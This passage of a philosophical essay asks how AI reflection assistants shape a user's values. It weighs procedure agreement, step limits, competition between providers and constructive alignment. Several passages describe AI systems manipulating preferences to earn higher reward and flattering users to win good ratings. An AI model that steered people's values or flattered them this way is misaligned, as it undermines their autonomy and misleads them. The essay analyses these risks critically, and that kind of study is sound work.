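In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley experiment, the order in which people saw two cases determined whether at least 21 in every 100 rated them alike, setting aside sampling error. A realist who thinks the cases either do or don't deserve the same rating can infer that at least 10 of those 100 people answered wrongly. The procedure is then right for at most 90 users in 100.

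The calculation gives an upper limit on reliability but no lower limit, because the users whom order doesn't influence could all be consistently mistaken. It also supports the realist's reply only if realism is true. Someone who thinks reflection creates values can't call the 10 people wrong, and needs another explanation of why the order shouldn't have determined the outcome for them.

### Upbringing and other unchosen influences

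Perhaps the objection proves too much. If giving someone values she hasn't chosen is enough to disqualify a reflection procedure, it seems to disqualify every upbringing too. Ines's parents and teachers also gave her values she hadn't chosen, and nobody asked them to be neutral.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of how common such influences are. It cites research suggesting that early life conditions shape people's core values. Tools influence what people notice and which actions seem possible, and even asking people what they prefer can change their answer. After choosing, people often value the option they took more highly, mostly when their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. Ines might therefore grow more attached to staying because she had decided to stay, even if she had reflected with a pencil and no assistant.

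Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems that structure interaction are never neutral. They want designers to govern how AI influences people's preferences, so that the changes remain coherent, well informed and protected from manipulation, and people would endorse them on reflection. These standards are also contestable. For example, a convert who abandons all his former beliefs may object to the demand for coherence. But it seems unreasonable to make designers wait for a value-free definition of manipulation before they guard against it.

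An opponent can answer that a company, unlike a mother or a village, sells things and can influence a million people with one template. Those differences matter, but they don't fully explain what is wrong. A public library also influences many people, and a single employer in a small town may have far too much power over a few.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom offers a better explanation. Pettit says that one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices as he pleases and she can't check that power. A slave with a kind master may do what she likes all her life, but she is still unfree because he could stop her whenever he wanted. A friend who persuades Ines to take the post influences her without dominating her, because she could have argued with him, asked someone else or ignored him.

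Parents are the hardest case for this distinction because a small child can't check them at all. But other people can check them through the law, which requires parents to educate their children and lets a court remove a child from parents who abuse her. Most societies limit what parents may do but don't ask them to keep values out of how they raise their children. Culture is a different case because no single person decides what it will pass on next year, although it can give fathers or husbands the power to dominate.

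A company may hold the kind of power Pettit describes. If it can change the order of topics without telling anyone, it has power over Ines's reflection even if it never does so. She can close the assistant, but that is a weak check if she never learns of the change or if every other assistant uses the same template.

### Is the real complaint about accountability?

Suppose two assistants both put the care first. The company behind the first can change the template whenever it likes and answers to nobody. Users of the second can challenge the template before an independent body that can overrule the company. Both procedures contain the same values, so the complaint that a procedure contains values applies equally to both. Yet most people would object much more strongly to the first company, and to that extent they are worried about the designer's unchecked power.

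Put this way, the complaint can be answered. An engineer can't write a template without values, but the company he works for can be required to answer for the values it chose. This framing also explains why Baum's point about public decisions doesn't defeat procedural legitimacy. Before any vote, somebody has to decide whose views count, and it matters a great deal whether others can later reverse that decision.

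The change doesn't resolve every complaint about content. Suppose the independent body hears every objection to a template that encourages daughters but not sons to give up their careers, and then approves the template. Ines could have had a fair chance to contest it and still be right that it is sexist. She would then be objecting to the value itself, and would have to argue that equality matters more than whatever the body was trying to protect.

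Accountability also doesn't settle whether the results of reflection are a person's own. In the toy model, Ines decides to stay whichever company's assistant she uses, because both put the care first. The independent body changes who could have altered that order, but not its effect on her. On Oshana's account, the second company has improved her position, but her wish to stay would still have to pass Frankfurt's or Christman's test to count as her own.

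A political prisoner also lives under other people's unchecked power, but her convictions may be entirely her own. Whether power is checked is therefore a separate question from whether a person's values are her own. Checking a designer's power removes one serious wrong, but a person who has never suffered that wrong may still hold values she got from somebody else's alphabetical list.

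## How can less be made to depend on the designer?

An engineer's alphabetical list can determine what Ines wants only if his template is the only one she uses to reflect. Less would depend on him if the assistant also took her question through other procedures and told her which answers stayed the same.

### Relying on what the procedures agree about

Economists face a similar problem when people choose differently depending on how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking two options only when a person's choices between them don't conflict. Roughly, she unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is also available. A label, a default or the order of a list may influence her, but the economist doesn't count it as part of what she chose.

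The rule concerns choices, but a company could extend it to the conclusions of reflection by treating each admissible procedure as another way of presenting the options. Suppose there are five such procedures, and Ines would answer four questions as follows.

| Question | Socratic questioning | Journaling | Debate | Future selves | Talks with relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a later start date? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
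| Ask her brother to share the care? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take the post? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| If she stays, move into her mother's house? | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The assistant would report the first two answers and tell her that the procedures disagree about the rest. She could write to the employer and phone her brother that evening.

Now someone adds a sixth procedure, in which a family elder advises Ines. She would still ask for a later start date, but she would come to think that a sister shouldn't press her brother for help. The procedures now agree only on the later start date. Whoever added the sixth one has changed what the assistant may tell Ines, even though nothing about her or her family is different.

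Bernheim and Rangel make the general point that accepting more conditions of choice can only remove rankings, and accepting fewer can only add them. A company that wanted Ines to stay at home could drop Socratic questioning and the debate, and the other three procedures would unanimously reject the post. A company that wanted the assistant to keep quiet about her brother would need to include only one procedure that dissented. Keeping quiet has consequences too, because Ines does all the nursing until somebody asks her brother to help.

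Counting votes would be easier to rig than the agreement rule. The post loses three to two in the table, but it would win four to three if the company added two near-copies of the debate. Under the agreement rule, adding a copy that always gives the same answers as the original makes no difference.

Agreement can also be a coincidence. If each procedure produced its answers by tossing a coin, all five would agree on a given question with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. With ten procedures, the probability would fall to one in 512 if they were independent, but they might not be if one team wrote them all. Since Ines can't go through five procedures without the earlier ones influencing her later answers, the assistant would have to predict most of the table. An error in its model of her could produce the same wrong answer in every column.

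The rule has a good formal defence. Bernheim and Rangel show that it ranks more options than any other rule that never overrules a choice made under accepted conditions. Its rankings also cannot be circular. If it ranked the post above the job at the botanical garden, the garden job above the care, and the care above the post, Ines could choose none of the three when all were available, and she has to choose one.

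But an assistant can't safely combine the rankings to infer new ones. Suppose that when offered two options at a time, she would take the post over the garden job, the garden job over the care, and the care over the post. When offered all three, she would take the post. The rule then ranks the post above the garden job and the garden job above the care, but it doesn't rank the post against the care, because she would take each of them in some case where the other is available.

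### Deciding which procedures count

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know which side the traffic comes from, so their stepping out isn't evidence that they want to be run over. Psychology, neuroscience or a simple test of what someone knows can help identify such cases. An assistant could ask Ines a few factual questions after each procedure and discard any procedure that left her wrongly believing the contract allowed no home visits.

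That test requires few value judgments, but it doesn't settle the hard cases, because Ines might understand every fact equally well after talking to the elder and after journaling. Asking her to choose between the procedures wouldn't settle them either. On Bernheim and Rangel's account, that would be one more choice, made under its own conditions, and giving it a higher status would need further justification.

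They suggest that anyone who disputes an exclusion should check how much the conclusions depend on it. The company could publish this check. The conclusion that Ines should ask for a later start date holds with or without the elder, but the conclusion that she should ask her brother for help depends on leaving the elder out. Someone still has to draw up the list, but if Ines disagreed with the list, she would know which conclusions to distrust.

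Some economists think unanimity is too strict a requirement. In *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, Mandler (2014) studies a closely related rule and finds that slight differences between a person's preferences under different presentations can leave every allocation of goods optimal, meaning that no change counts as an agreed improvement. The rule then gives no grounds for correcting a small distortion.

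How much this matters to Ines depends on the decision she faces. Suppose the five procedures lead her to want to spend 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 hours a week with her mother, and under each she prefers options closer to that figure. Under all five she prefers 19 hours to 10, but their results conflict on any move between 19 and 23. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this undecided range shrinks towards a single answer as the effect of presentation disappears. That is a good reply about hours, because the range is narrow and a mistake within it would do little harm. It doesn't help with the post, where a small difference between procedures could decide whether she goes or stays.

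### Small steps, each approved before the next

A designer could have Ines approve one modest improvement, such as a week of proper sleep, and let the rested Ines decide what to do next, rather than specify the whole procedure in advance. She might read the contract carefully, then visit a family who had faced the same decision. Few people would object to these early steps, and each should leave her better able to judge the next. But the obvious improvements eventually run out, and she has to decide whether to practise detachment or sympathy, a choice that being well rested doesn't settle.

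A series of approved steps can also end somewhere she would have refused to go. Suppose her career has a weight of 60 out of 100 in her decision, and at every stage she accepts any exercise that changes this by 5 points or less. After ten exercises that all push the same way, the weight is:

60 − (10 × 5) = 10

On the first evening, she would have rejected any procedure that took it below 40. But she approved every step, and now that it is at 10, she may be glad she did.

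*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a familiar version of this, in which someone playing a computer game at midnight keeps allowing himself ten more minutes until the sun comes up. The essay recommends committing early in the evening to stopping at midnight. When midnight comes, he shouldn't compare it with ten past, because he will always prefer ten past. The player regrets the night in the morning, but Ines may have no regrets, so she needs a limit set in advance more than he does.

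The assistant could compare each proposed step with a statement she wrote at the start. If she had set her limit at 40, it would allow four steps and refuse the fifth. If it checked only after every fifth step, she would already be at 35 and might no longer want to go back. So the assistant has to check before each step, or a friend she named at the start has to be able to reverse the step.

The drawback is that 60 may have been the mistake. Ines could allow an exception for reasons she would have recognised on the first evening, in the spirit of Shemmer's rule for advisers. Learning that her mother would prefer a care home would qualify, but growing used to the idea of leaving would not. The designer would still choose the size of the steps and the next exercise. If the exercises pushed the other way, the same willingness to accept 5 points at a time would take Ines from 60 to 100 in eight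 steps.

### Leaving, and asking a rival

Ines can also take her question to another company. The right to leave protects her more if she can take her records with her, especially the notes she made before the first conversation. A rival could start from those notes instead of from her latest views. If its procedure led to the same answer, she would have some reason to think that the first company's template hadn't produced it, while an opposite answer would show her how unsettled the question was. The second attempt wouldn't be fully independent, because she would already have gone through the first, but she could make it without anyone's permission.

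Her ability to leave also limits a company's power to act on her without her consent, which Pettit calls domination. And a company that knows she may compare it with a rival has a reason to steer her less.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a formal argument that competition can help even when every provider is biased. The model extends Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the prosecutor example, to conversations between a user and several AI systems whose goals differ from hers. The user can do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to her own (that is, if her goals lie approximately within the "convex hull" of theirs).

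Suppose Ines gives her career a weight of 0.55 and her mother 0.45. The recruitment agency's assistant uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a carers' charity's assistant uses 0.2 and 0.8. Neither suits her, but an equal mixture does:

- Career: (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55
- Mother: (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45

If the charity closed and the only other provider gave Ines's career a weight of 0.7, no mixture could give it less, and the condition would fail. It would also fail if she cared a great deal about solitude and no provider gave it any weight.

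*Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports tests on film recommendations and ethical judgments. The researchers varied a prompt to make a language model produce many different sets of goals, and mixtures of these soon came close to a target even when no single set did. In simulations, competition reliably made users better off when the condition held. These results support the mathematics, but varying a prompt is much easier than finding companies with different interests. The mathematical model also assumes that the user has her own goals for the providers to serve. Ines's goals are partly formed by the conversations, so competition may be better at protecting wants she already has than at determining which new ones should count.

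Competition achieves much less if the providers are alike. Suppose each assistant has a 50% chance of failing to mention the garden job. If Ines consults three that fail independently, the chance that none mentions it is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If all three run on the same model and share its blind spots, the chance could remain 50%, and consulting three brands would give her the false impression that she had checked.

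Shared incentives can have the same effect across different models. If every company earns more when users rate conversations highly, each has a reason to flatter users, and the ones that don't may lose customers. Sharma found that users often approved of potentially disempowering conversations, which makes this a serious risk. Ines could more easily choose a rerun worth her time if companies published which model each product uses, or if at least one provider had a different source of income. Both changes depend on rules that a single user can't impose.

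### Advice that she may decline

The company could also change what it claims about the result. The assistant could tell Ines where several procedures led and let her decide, instead of announcing what she really wants. The conclusion would then have only as much authority as she gave it.

This suits the view that people partly create their values by choosing. She might trust a version of herself who had slept well and spent a month among carers. She might have less trust in a version with a vastly enlarged mind who recommended a life she couldn't understand and said she would see the point later. She could decline either version's advice, even if every procedure had produced it.

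*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* gives another reason to let Ines decline. Setting up a reflection procedure already takes judgment, so if she is competent to do that, it isn't obvious why she must wait until the end to form any other convictions. Gloor suggests that people's intuitions may be more reliable about basic moral questions than about how to arrange a series of experiments in virtual reality. Ines, for example, has known her mother for thirty-six years but has never designed a procedure for discovering her own values.

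The assistant's wording would have to match what the procedures found. "Three of five procedures led you to stay" is easier to question than "You would want to stay", because rejecting the latter feels like misunderstanding oneself. The assistant could also ask for the person's own view before showing her the procedures' results. The designer still makes these choices, and can make advice so insistent that being free to refuse it means little.

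### When the AI has to act without asking

Treating the results as advice gives no guidance when the person can't respond. Suppose Ines is at a field site without a signal when the hospital decides to discharge her mother. A care home has one temporary place, which goes to another family at six o'clock unless somebody accepts it. Her AI agent can accept the place or let it go, but it can't advise her.

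If the agent accepts the place, it relies on a forecast of what she would want, and a forecast lacks the authority of reflection she has carried out herself. It could prefer actions she can undo, which favours accepting if she can cancel later, but some decisions have no reversible option. An agent that made hundreds of small decisions a day also couldn't ask her about them all without wearing her out, so somebody has to decide when it should ask.

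Acting for someone is harder still if the AI can change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting the AI influence the person's reward function, which scores events by how much she values them. The same event may then score well by her later values and badly by her earlier ones. The paper shows that existing ways of training AI may systematically reward questionable influence. For example, if an assistant could earn 8 points by satisfying a family-minded Ines but only 6 by satisfying an ambitious one, it would score higher by making her family-minded first.

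One cautious response is to accept only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. This resembles the agreement rule, with the possible versions of Ines in place of the procedures. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so using it would often lead to inaction. In Ines's case, doing nothing means losing the place at the care home.

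### Governing the influence itself

Kanwal and Tran instead propose limiting how an AI may change people while it tries to improve their lives. Their "constructive alignment", from a January 2026 workshop paper, treats a person's preferences and beliefs as part of the system that the AI affects, along with the outside world. Kanwal and Tran turn their standards of coherence, accurate belief and endorsement on reflection into constraints on the AI. To protect the person from manipulation, they also limit how far it may move her preferences from a baseline. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

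The endorsement condition has a familiar weakness, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences she has at the end. An assistant that changed her values thoroughly enough would pass. The limit on influence therefore has to do most of the work. It compares her average preferences with the AI to her average preferences under the baseline. If the baseline is no assistant at all, the engineer's coin toss between templates would count as no influence, because its two results cancel out, although every possible version of Ines has moved by 0.5. Measuring each version's distance before averaging would correct this:

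½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5

The baseline matters just as much. If the company chose evenings with Ines's relatives as the baseline, moving her towards her mother might count as no influence. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they leave the baseline, the measures and the permitted amounts open. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's present preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

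So far, constructive alignment is more a way of describing the problem than a method for solving it, and the paper doesn't test it on people or on an AI system. It is most useful for separating what the AI does from how designers and institutions set up the interaction. An auditor could ask a company to state its baseline and its limits, then recalculate the figures with different ones. The company would still choose the settings, but it could no longer present them as technical details.

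### What each method leaves to the designer

| Method | Protects against | Costs | A designer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between procedures | One template determining the answer | Silence on the questions that divide them | Which procedures are admissible |
| Small steps with a check against the start | Sudden changes and slow drift | Time, and some corrections she needed | The size and order of the steps |
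| Exit, reruns and competition | Dependence on one company | Repeating a painful and private story to strangers | What she can take with her, and how much providers differ |
| Results as advice | A company speaking in her name | Guidance when she can't respond | The wording, and when the AI acts without asking |

A company could combine these methods. While Ines was at the field site, her agent could act on whatever all the procedures agreed on, and explain each decision when she was back in range so that she could reverse it. The procedures might still disagree about the care home, so before she left, the agent could ask her what to do if a place came up, and give the hospital her brother's number.
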